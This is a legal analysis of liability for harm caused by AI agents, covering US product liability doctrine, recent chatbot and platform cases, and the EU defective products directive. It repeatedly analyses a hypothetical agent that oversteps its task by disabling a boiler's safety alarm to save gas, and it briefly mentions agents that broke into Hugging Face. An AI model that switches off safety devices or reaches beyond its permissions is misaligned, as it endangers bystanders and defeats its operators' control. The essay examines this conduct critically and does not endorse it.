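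A more cautious model might halve the chance of the boiler accident, preventing $2,500 of expected loss. But it might also refuse legitimate adjustments and lose $1,500 of the $2,500 that the agent saves in gas. If it sometimes shut the boiler down in freezing weather, it might add $1,500 of expected damage from burst pipes. The change would then cost $3,000 to prevent $2,500 of harm, so it would not be a reasonable alternative design, even though it would have made this tenant safer.

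These effects are hard to establish in court. In a case about a saw, an expert can draw a better guard and perhaps build one. To show that different training would have kept the alarm on, the tenant's expert would need access to the model, a lot of computing power and many test runs, because a model can behave differently when it repeats the same task. The laboratory could reply that nobody knows what else the new training would have changed.

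Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to propose safeguards outside the model, such as locks, narrower permissions and approval steps. This makes the integrator a more promising defendant than the developer, unless they are the same company. A rival product that did the same job without touching alarms would also be good evidence that a safer agent could still be useful.

### How strict is strict liability?

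The calculation for the lock has the same form as Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Sharkey calls the risk-utility test "negligence-inflected" and notes that most courts judge warnings by whether they were reasonable. So a victim who cannot identify a worthwhile precaution will often lose under either negligence or product liability. If the vendor had installed the lock and an accident had happened anyway, the tenant would probably have no design claim. Tenants would bear the remaining $500 of expected loss, just as they bear the loss that remains after a careful deployer's approvals. Full strict liability would shift that $500 to the vendor.

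Negligence and design claims still differ. A negligence claim concerns the vendor's conduct, so the vendor can point to months of testing and to competitors who sold agents without locks. A design claim mainly concerns whether the agent should have had a lock. A distributor that resold the agent can also be liable, even if it designed nothing. But the Restatement (Third) counts only foreseeable risks when judging a design, so the maker's knowledge also matters.

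### When a malfunction is enough

Sometimes a plaintiff can win without identifying the specific defect. Under the Restatement (Third), a court may infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. The plaintiffs in *Vandermark* relied on similar reasoning about the Ford's brakes. A plaintiff who can use this inference does not need to show an alternative design.

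It works best when a product plainly fails at its job, such as an agent that deletes files when told to archive them. The boiler agent did reduce the gas bill, so the vendor would say that it worked and that the tenant's objection is to its design. She could answer that any heating product is also meant to keep the boiler safe.

She would also have to deal with other explanations, such as an employee telling the agent to turn the alarm off, a hacker taking control, or the property manager altering the boiler. Complete logs would show each instruction and command, so she could be better placed to do this than the plaintiffs in *Vandermark*, whose car was a wreck.

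A mistake does not always imply a defect, though. A car that leaves the factory with brakes that seize is defective even if it is one in a million, but an agent that makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 10,000 may be as reliable as any agent anyone knows how to build. A court would have to apply the risk-utility test again to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

### Product or service?

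All this assumes that the agent is a product. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Services are excluded, which Sharkey traces to courts' reluctance to impose strict liability on professionals such as doctors and architects, who sell skill and judgment.

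American courts have traditionally treated software as a service or as information, not as a product. Berbari and Laws's *From Code to Courtroom* cites rulings that video games, a retailer's website and the Airbnb app were not products. Some states' statutes require a product to be tangible. Tennessee's covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's is similar. Judges in those states have less freedom to extend product liability law to an AI agent, whatever the policy arguments.

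The older cases also separate physical things from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them almost like instruments. The ruling makes a product claim harder for someone injured by a chatbot's advice. The boiler case is easier because the agent sent a command to a machine, and the harm did not depend on the tenant reading or believing anything.

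The vendor's best argument is that it sells a continuing service, since it hosts the agent, charges a subscription and adapts it to each building. Sharkey would look instead at whether the software is mass-produced, pointing out that the Restatement treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. On that basis, a heating agent that the vendor sells to thousands of buildings is a product, even if each building needs its own settings. An agent trained on a single law firm's work looks more like a service.

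Recent courts have often avoided a single answer to whether software is a product. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot character. The company argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the product claims. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The product claims could therefore proceed where they alleged that the app failed to check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content,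 but not where they concerned what the characters told the boy.

The distinction is hard to maintain because the conversations themselves allegedly harmed him. Conway answered that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The same reasoning would fit an agent, since a missing lock is part of the design regardless of what led the model to send the command.

The parties in *Garcia* later settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The caution is fair, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

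A federal court in Kansas took a similar approach in *Doe v. Lyft* (2024). The ride-hailing company had approved a driver whose photograph did not match the licence submitted with the application. The driver and an accomplice then sexually assaulted a passenger. The court let the product claim proceed because the alleged harm resulted from the app's system for verifying drivers. It rejected the idea that software is always or never a product, and it did not decide whether the verification system was defective.

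An earlier Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft*, is closer to the tenant's position because the victim was a bystander. A Lyft driver hit a pedestrian, who claimed the app was dangerous because drivers had to look away from the road to answer its requests. The court treated the app as a product, partly because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

Legislators can settle more directly whether AI systems are products, as the EU has done in its new directive. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would classify them as products.

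### The verdict against Meta

Litigation in California shows how much a victim can win without a product claim. Thousands of people have sued social media companies there over features that allegedly addict children. In 2023 a federal judge examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims, including those about age verification and limits on screen time. In the parallel state litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products.

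Kuhl dismissed the product claims but let a negligence claim continue. She reasoned that the platforms were intangible and gave each user a different experience. Both design tests assume that a product is "a static thing" (quoted in Sharkey) with a recognisable function, whereas people use social media for many different purposes. Kuhl also thought the plaintiffs were really complaining about deliberate conduct, because they alleged that the companies had chosen the harmful features to keep children online.

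The first of these state cases to reach a verdict concerned K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram", according to Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), and found that it had failed to give adequate warnings. The form did not mention a defect or strict liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that courts should treat platforms as products, confirms that the product claims never reached the jury. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's statement that the jury had applied "product liability logic" to an algorithm is therefore misleading.

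The jury also found Google's YouTube negligent. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and two of the twelve jurors consistently opposed holding the companies liable, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

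If a court took Kuhl's view of the boiler agent, the tenant could still argue that a careful vendor would have spent $300 to prevent $4,500 of expected loss. She could no longer rely on California's rule that the manufacturer must justify its design, and she could no longer sue an innocent distributor, but her best evidence would be the same.

### The case for product liability

Sharkey argues that courts should decide whether AI is a product by looking at the purposes of product liability, above all controlling mass-produced risks. One flaw in a widely sold model or agent can injure people in many places, as a flaw in a car can. That danger doesn't depend on physical form, so she thinks courts should stop treating tangibility as decisive.

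Sharkey also thinks that product liability would reveal information about AI that regulators don't yet have. She compares AI to prescription drugs. Drug companies test a medicine before approval, but some side effects appear only after a much larger and more varied population starts taking it. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep looking for these effects, and regulators can use what they find. She expects AI to need both regulation and liability eventually, and thinks lawsuits are especially valuable while rules for AI are still missing.

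The argument is persuasive on testing, but liability can also discourage a company from investigating. A vendor that looks for dangerous behaviour may create documents that a plaintiff later uses to prove the danger was foreseeable. Drug companies are less able to stay ignorant because the law requires them to monitor their products after sale, but most agent vendors have no equivalent duty.

One objection to Sharkey's position is that AI has no fixed purpose. Kuhl made this point about social media, and it applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model that can write poems or control a boiler. Without a fixed purpose, it is hard to list a design's benefits or know what consumers expect. One reply is to judge particular features, as the federal court did, and another is to judge the agent the vendor sold. The vendor marketed this one for heating apartment buildings, so a jury can compare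 the gas it saves with the injuries it causes. The objection is stronger when the claim is against the laboratory, whose model has many other uses.

Sharkey's own reply relies on a US Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*. A manufacturer had supplied turbines without asbestos, and another company's asbestos parts were added later. The Court held that the turbine maker could have a duty to warn. Sharkey concludes that AI companies may be liable for dangers that others introduce, if the companies had reason to know about those dangers. But *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part. A heating agent does not require access to the alarm to save gas, so a court would have to extend the precedent somewhat to apply it here.

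A second objection is that an agent may change after the sale, while a plaintiff ordinarily must prove the product was defective when the seller supplied it. Suppose the boiler agent keeps notes on what saves gas and learns in its third month that disabling the alarm helps. The vendor could say it sold a safe agent. The tenant could reply that the ability to learn without limits was part of the original design, and that the lock would still have worked in the third month. If the vendor caused the change by installing a new model, the tenant could treat the update as a new design.

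Sharkey adds that a manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller may have to warn customers about a substantial danger that it later discovers or should have discovered. She concludes that AI developers cannot test a model before release and then ignore how it behaves in use. This is a sound answer to the claim that product liability cannot cope with change. But the duty to warn depends on what a reasonable seller would do, so the tenant would again be arguing about negligence.

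### Losses that are only financial

The economic loss rule is a more serious obstacle for many victims of AI agents. It bars most tort claims for financial losses that do not result from an injury to the plaintiff or damage to the plaintiff's other property. A buyer whose product merely works badly normally has to rely on the contract. In litigation over Ford's MyFord Touch dashboard software, for example, a federal court dismissed Colorado buyers' product claims under that state's version of the rule.

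The rule does not affect the tenant's claim for burns. Suppose the accident also closes the building for two weeks, and a café on the ground floor loses $40,000 in sales. If steam ruined the café's ovens, its owner could claim for the ovens and probably for the sales lost while replacing them. If the café was undamaged but had to close, the owner would usually recover nothing in tort from the vendor. Many office agents handle only money, bookings and records, so the rule could exclude much of the harm they do. If an agent deletes a company's data, the parties may first have to argue over whether the data is property.

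The usual justification is that businesses can divide financial risks by contract. This makes sense for the property manager, which could have negotiated with the vendor over unexpectedly high gas bills, but the café owner had no such chance. Courts also refuse such claims because one accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people. Sharkey's argument about mass-produced risk does not remove that concern and may strengthen it.

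Victims can sometimes avoid the rule by alleging an intentional wrong or the breach of a duty that does not depend on a defective product, as in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's allegations. Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. When her lawyer told her that she could not, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT said she had, and she dismissed her lawyers. Nippon says that she then used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings, one of which cited an invented case.

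Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. It wants OpenAI to pay its legal costs, which Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* puts at $300,000. Epstein Becker Green describes this as a service theory, because Nippon treats OpenAI as a provider of professional advice rather than the maker of a defective product.

The theory may avoid the economic loss rule, but it requires Nippon to prove knowledge or intent for some of its claims. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that predicts text and can have neither. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, as shown by how it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them, and cites OpenAI's description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on their goal. But a company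 can describe software as pursuing a goal without admitting that the software has a legally relevant state of mind.

The case was still pending in October 2026. By then, Nippon had also argued in a brief that if ChatGPT is a tool, "traditional products liability doctrine" makes OpenAI responsible for it. The argument has some appeal as a response to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT, but a separate product liability claim for $300,000 in legal fees would face an obstacle in the economic loss rule.

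## When the AI model is a component of someone else's product

The laboratory in the boiler case supplied only the model inside the vendor's heating agent. Whether the tenant can recover from the laboratory as well as the vendor depends largely on the component rule, the same rule that protects a supplier of brakes that are not defective.

### The American component rule

Under Section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court found that every court to face the question had adopted a rule of this kind.

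McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses in a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses, and each had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when anything broke it. The factory's layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court rejected his claims against Komatsu, partly because the presses had been safe when they left Komatsu's factory. The federal appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law included the component rule. The Tennessee court adopted the rule, as stated in section 5, but did not decide whether Komatsu should win.

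The usual justification for the rule is that suppliers should not have to check their customers' designs. In an earlier case that the Tennessee Supreme Court discussed, a furnace maker knew how a foundry planned to install the furnace. The installation left an open pit, and a worker fell in. The furnace maker was not liable, because the furnace worked properly and the foundry had created the pit. The same reasoning helps a laboratory whose customers use one model for heating, payroll and medical records, since the laboratory cannot become an expert in all of them.

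But the boiler case differs from *Davis* in one important way, because the model sent the command that disabled the boiler alarm, whereas Komatsu's press did not switch off its own light curtain.

The rule also protects a supplier only when someone has made its component into a different product. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from metal, plaster and sand that several companies had supplied. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the component rule because the materials themselves had allegedly injured him while he used them as the suppliers intended. By analogy, a laboratory could not rely on the rule if the property manager had connected the laboratory's own ready-made agent to the boiler. The tenant might also argue that a hosted model never becomes part of another product, since it runs unchanged on the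 laboratory's servers. A court could reply that the vendor's tools and permissions had turned a text generator into a heating controller.

### Is overstepping a defect in the model?

Under the first part of section 5, the tenant must show that the model was defective in itself. The judge in the furnace case considered whether the furnace was defective in its own function, which was to heat and store metal. A model that a laboratory sells for use in agents is meant to pursue goals within sensible limits. If the model recognised the alarm as a safety device and disabled it anyway, it failed at that function, and it might do the same in a factory or a hospital.

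The vendor looks more responsible if it labelled the alarm "cutout 3" and told the model it could adjust every setting, because a careful person with no other information might also have switched the alarm off. The agent's logs should show what the model was told, though a model's written explanation of its reasons is not always accurate.

An expert could also test the agent in a simulated building, changing one part at a time. Suppose the results were these:

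| Version of the agent | Times it disabled the alarm in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original model, no lock | 40 |
| Rival model, no lock | 2 |
| Original model, lock added | 4 |

The vendor would compare the first two rows and blame the model. The laboratory would compare the first and third and blame the missing lock. Both could be right, because a product can have two defects that both contribute to an injury. The tenant can therefore sue both companies without choosing between their explanations. The laboratory's better defence is that the rival model performs worse at other tasks, which again raises the difficulty of judging a trained model by its risks and benefits.

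To get around that difficulty, Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the laboratory liable however carefully it had worked. This is convincing if, say, a labelling error had rewarded the model for disabling alarms, because the laboratory would have departed from its own plan. It is less convincing if the laboratory deliberately chose data that made the model more persistent, because that is a design decision and the tenant should have to show that it was a bad one.

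A laboratory might also call its model a raw material, since customers can make almost anything from it. The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016) explains that, under the Restatement, a supplier is liable for contaminated raw material, but basic materials such as sand, gravel and kerosene cannot be defectively designed. The comparison fails because a laboratory, unlike a supplier of sand, puts a great deal of effort into deciding how its product should behave.

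### Advice, safety tuning and updates

If the model was sound, the tenant must show, under the second part of section 5, that the laboratory substantially participated in designing the agent. Under the Restatement's commentary, which the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted, a supplier participates if, at the manufacturer's invitation, it designs a component specifically for the product or helps alter the product to fit the component. It also participates if it has a substantial role in choosing the component. Building a part to the customer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical advice alone.

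A laboratory's published usage guidance is therefore unlikely to count as participation. It is general advice, and treating it as participation would give laboratories a reason to publish less of it. The laboratory's work is likely to count if its engineers spend a month with the vendor, choose the model, write the agent's instructions and decide which boiler controls the agent can reach.

Safety tuning, the training that discourages a model from harmful behaviour, normally happens before the laboratory knows who its customers are. It is part of the component's own design, so bad tuning matters under the first part of the rule. Tuning a model specifically for the vendor's heating agent would be much closer to participation.

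Responsibility for updates is harder to assign, because the traditional rule is designed for a supplier that has no further contact with a part after delivering it. A vendor that tests a new version of the model and decides to adopt it has made the design choice. But if the laboratory retires the old version and automatically moves every customer to the new one, the laboratory has chosen which component goes into the agent. The tenant could reasonably call that a substantial role. She could also treat the new version as a new component that was defective from the start.

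The closest American ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the chatbot case in which Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the product claims proceed. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that the model behind the app originated at Google. Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier if the app's makers had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided computing services that the product could not have existed without. Conway found that these allegations, if true, would make Google liable under section 5. Google responded that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360.

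The ruling would reach very far if supplying computing power were enough to count as participation, since every hosted model depends on it. Conway contrasted *Garcia* with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker and still had not participated substantially. The ruling is easier to defend if it rests on the whole relationship between Google and the startup. On a separate claim, Conway noted that Google's services had allegedly been tailored to the startup's needs and were available only to highly sophisticated customers. A vendor that signs up for standard access to a model has no such relationship with the laboratory.

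### Selling to a buyer who knows the danger

A laboratory can also argue that the vendor already understood the risk. *Webb* shows how far this argument goes. Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which made pipes and building materials. Johns-Manville had known about the dangers of asbestos since the 1930s, and one expert knew of no American company that understood them better. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled its pipes in the 1970s without any warning on them. Doctors diagnosed him with a fatal cancer in 2011.

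The California Supreme Court held that a supplier of a dangerous material can fulfil its duty to warn the people who eventually encounter it by warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer sophisticated enough to know the danger. In either case, the supplier must also reasonably rely on the buyer to warn those people. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to warn others, and whether the supplier could warn them directly. The court held that the trial judge was wrong to set aside the jury's verdict against Special Electric, so even Johns-Manville's expertise did not automatically protect its supplier.

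A laboratory that warns vendors that its model sometimes ignores the limits of a task could rely on this defence if the tenant complained about missing warnings. It would have a strong case if the vendor were a large software company with its own safety team, and a weaker one if the vendor were a three-person company founded last year. The defence would not apply to a claim that the model was badly designed.

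### Europe's new directive

The main European text is the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Directives do not normally create obligations between private parties until a country has written them into its law. In a country that missed the deadline, the tenant would have to rely on the existing national statute, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

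Agents released before the cutoff stay under the old rules, even if they cause harm in 2028. A substantial modification after the cutoff could bring them under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

The directive avoids the American argument over whether software is a product or a service by treating it as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If the vendor built its agent on a model that volunteers had released in this way, the vendor, not the volunteers, would be liable for defects in the model. A free download does not qualify for the exemption if a company supplies it commercially or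 under a licence that restricts what people can do with it.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to learn affects its safety. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purposes, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The vendor therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to touch the alarm.

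Under the directive, the maker of the finished product is liable for defects in its components as well as its own work. The component maker is also liable if its component was defective and made the product defective. This rule would cover a model running on the laboratory's servers, because a component can be software or a digital service that the product needs to function. Unlike section 5, the directive has no separate rule for a supplier that helps integrate a sound component. A laboratory that does enough of the work to effectively develop the agent might count as the agent's manufacturer instead.

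As the component maker, the laboratory escapes liability if it proves that the defect was attributable to the agent's design or to the vendor's instructions. In the test results above, the laboratory would point to the missing lock, and the vendor would point to the rival model. The tenant could recover in full from the vendor while the two companies argued.

### Control after the sale

Under the old approach, a manufacturer was usually responsible only for the state of a product when it left the factory. The new directive extends this responsibility for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply software updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, a related digital service or a substantial modification within its control, or if it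 failed to supply an update needed for safety.

If the boiler agent learned to disable the alarm only in its third month, a vendor covered by the directive could not argue that the agent was safe when sold, as long as the vendor could still update the software. The same would be true if the laboratory had replaced the model with the vendor's consent, and both companies could then be liable.

The directive does not require anyone to provide updates. But a vendor that learns of the alarm problem and does nothing risks paying for the resulting injuries. It would have a better defence if it had issued a fix and the property manager had not installed it.

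The manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available, rather than just its own, was insufficient to reveal the defect. For products still within its control, this includes knowledge gained during the period of control. Agents' tendency to overstep their instructions is now widely known, so this defence would probably fail in the boiler case. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product if they have a good public-interest reason.

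### How the tenant would prove her case

A European tenant would still have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But the directive gives her several ways to overcome a lack of evidence.

First she would need enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the steam burns and a maintenance report showing that software had turned off the alarm. The court would then have to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, which could include logs, test results and earlier complaints. The court could also make the vendor compile new documents or explain technical material clearly. Disclosure must be proportionate, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets.

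The court would presume that the agent was defective if the vendor refused, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A missing log can be enough to raise this presumption if the law required the product to keep one. Once the tenant had established a defect, the court would presume that the defect caused her injury if the injury was typical of it.

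The most important presumption for AI applies even when the vendor discloses everything. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the tenant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, which mention machine learning, a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. This matters most in the tenant's claim against the laboratory, because she would otherwise have to explain why training produced a particular behaviour. The defendants could rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that an employee turned the alarm off.

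These rules are much more generous to people than to businesses. Only natural persons can claim, and they can do so for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. The rules do not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or any data used professionally. The tenant could recover for her burns and her ruined furniture. If the agent deleted her family photographs, she could recover the cost of restoring them, but she would not usually have a financial loss if she could restore them free from a backup.

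The café downstairs would do worse than it might in the United States. Under the directive, the owner could not claim for the ovens, because they are professional property, or for purely financial losses. The owner would have to claim under other national laws, such as those on fault.

### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

Under the directive, the property manager can be liable as a manufacturer as well as for its own carelessness. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it supervised the agent carefully. The simplest way for the property manager to become one is to put its own name or trademark on the agent and present itself as the maker. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer if it puts the product into service commercially. That could extend product liability to a laboratory that uses its own agents without selling them, which American product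 law largely does not cover.

The other way is to modify the product substantially outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service. Product-safety law may say which modifications are substantial. In the Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, the European Union (2024) includes changes that affect a product's compliance with essential cybersecurity requirements or alter the purpose for which somebody assessed it. If no such threshold exists, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

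1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

**Changing the prompt** will seldom count as a substantial modification. If the vendor provides a box for instructions, it should expect customers to write in it, and the changes remain within its control if it has authorised them. Telling a heating agent to keep the flats at 19 degrees leaves the product as it was, but telling it to manage the building's fire doors might be a substantial modification, because that would give the agent a new purpose with new dangers. The property manager can still be negligent for writing an instruction even if it is not a substantial modification.

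**Adding tools** is riskier. Suppose the vendor let the agent read the alarm but not change it, and the property manager's programmer built a connection that allowed both. The connection created a new hazard by letting the agent do something the vendor had deliberately prevented. The property manager would probably become the manufacturer of the modified agent. It could not blame the vendor merely because the software made the connection possible. If the vendor had approved the connection, however, the change would be within the vendor's control and the vendor would remain responsible.

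**Fine-tuning** means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. Training it to write politer messages to tenants would probably not be a substantial modification, although the property manager should check that nothing else had changed. Training it on years of records in which the cheapest heating decisions scored highest could make it more willing to disable alarms. A property manager that did this to a downloaded model, without the maker's involvement, might well become a manufacturer. If the manager used a fine-tuning service sold by the laboratory, the laboratory would have authorised the change, so it would be harder to argue that the modification was outside the laboratory's control. The vendor could still argue that it was outside the vendor's control.

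**Swapping the model** is the strongest candidate, since the model determines most of what the agent does. If the property manager replaced the model with a cheaper one that the vendor had never tested, and the new model disabled alarms more often, both conditions would probably be met. If the vendor had offered both models in a menu, it would have authorised the swap and should have tested both. A vendor that swapped the model itself could not argue that the defect appeared after the sale.

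A deployer that becomes a manufacturer in this way has one special defence, which is to prove that the damage came from a part of the product its modification did not affect. A property manager that added a tool for emailing tenants could use this defence if the agent later disabled the alarm through the vendor's original controls.

American law reaches some of the same results through different rules. Under the Tennessee statute discussed in *Davis*, a manufacturer is not liable if an unforeseeable alteration made a safe product dangerous. The vendor might therefore have a defence if the unauthorised alarm connection caused the harm, but an ordinary change to the prompt would not give it one. But a property manager that altered an agent only for its own use would not have sold anything, so the tenant would normally have to sue the manager for negligence.

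### How the companies divide the loss

When several companies are liable under the directive, the tenant can recover her whole loss from any of them. The company that pays can then recover a share from the others under national law, a right known as contribution. An indemnity goes further and obliges one company to cover another's loss, often under a contract. American states differ on whether a victim can collect the whole loss from one defendant or only that defendant's share.

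In *Webb*, for example, the jury assigned 49% of the fault to the manufacturer Johns-Manville, 18% to its supplier Special Electric and 33% to others. The supplier's share was still substantial, even though Johns-Manville made the finished product.

Suppose a court awards the tenant $5 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the vendor, 30% to the laboratory and 20% to the property manager. If she collects it all from the vendor, the vendor can seek $1.5 million from the laboratory and $1 million from the property manager. Now suppose the vendor's contract caps the laboratory's liability at $200,000, and the cap covers claims for contribution. The vendor recovers only $1.2 million and bears the other $3.8 million. The laboratory pays 4% of the award, although the court held it 30% responsible.

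The contract could also shift more of the loss to the property manager. If the manager had agreed to indemnify the vendor against all claims arising from the manager's use of the agent, it might have to pay far more than its $1 million share. Courts sometimes interpret such promises narrowly, especially when a company wants to be indemnified for its own negligence.

To protect small software companies, the directive lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a supplier whose software, built into the manufacturer's product, proves defective. The supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. A startup that wrote the agent's boiler connection could benefit, but a large AI laboratory could not. The startup would still be liable to the tenant.

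These agreements normally don't bind the tenant, who did not sign them. The directive prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability even in a contract with the injured person, and it bars national laws that would cap that liability. In the United States, somebody who has accepted an AI company's terms may be in a weaker position than the tenant. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, warns that liability limits, indemnities and disclaimers distance AI companies from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to recover damages.

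Such terms can also hurt the tenant indirectly. In the example, the vendor must still pay $3.8 million after enforcing its contracts. If it has little money or insurance, it may become insolvent before it pays the tenant. She would lose the vendor's $2.5 million share where each defendant owes only its own share, but where she can collect the full amount from any liable defendant, she could collect that share from the laboratory instead. The laboratory's cap with the vendor would not limit her claim.

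## Self-driving cars: where the maker became the driver

In the crash at the traffic light, careless driving and defective brakes were separate explanations, and a victim could prove one without the other. But a self-driving car that runs a red light does so because of how a company designed and trained its software, so the victim can describe the same event as bad driving or bad design.

Whether she calls it bad driving or a design defect still affects what she has to prove. To show bad driving, she would compare the car's movements with what a careful person would have done at that junction, and the red light would usually be enough. To show a design defect, she would probably need an expert to propose safer software.

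### Assistance and automation

Engineers divide driving automation into six levels, but liability depends mainly on whether somebody has to watch the road. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, software steers and controls the speed, but a person remains the driver and must be ready to take over at any moment. With full automation, as in a robotaxi, nobody in the car has to watch. Some systems fall in between: they drive themselves in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and prompt the person to take over when those conditions end.

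The boiler agent was closer to full automation, because nobody was watching it. But if the vendor had sold it on the understanding that an employee would check its work, the vendor would argue, as carmakers have, that it had supplied only assistance.

### A motorcyclist sues over a car's driving

In December 2017 Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle through heavy traffic in San Francisco when he collided with a Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors was testing as a self-driving car. His lawyer quotes the complaint in *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018). It alleged that the person in the driver's seat had told the car to move into the left lane, that Nilsson rode forward once the car had cleared his path, and that the car then "suddenly veered back" and knocked him down.

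GM gave California's regulators a different account, according to Insurance Journal (2018). GM said the car had abandoned the lane change because another vehicle slowed down. As the car returned to the middle of its lane, Nilsson, who had been riding between two lanes, moved in beside it and grazed its side. GM also said the police blamed Nilsson for trying to pass. His lawyer replied that the police had not ticketed him.

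Nilsson sued GM for negligence rather than for a defect in the Bolt. He alleged that GM owed him a duty to make its car obey traffic laws, and that the car "drove in such a negligent manner" that it entered his lane. Under this theory, a court would judge the car's movements as if a person had made them and hold GM liable for them. Nilsson would not have had to argue about the software's design, but no court ruled on the theory because GM agreed to settle on undisclosed terms about four months after he sued.

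### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez was looking down, and the police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

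Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

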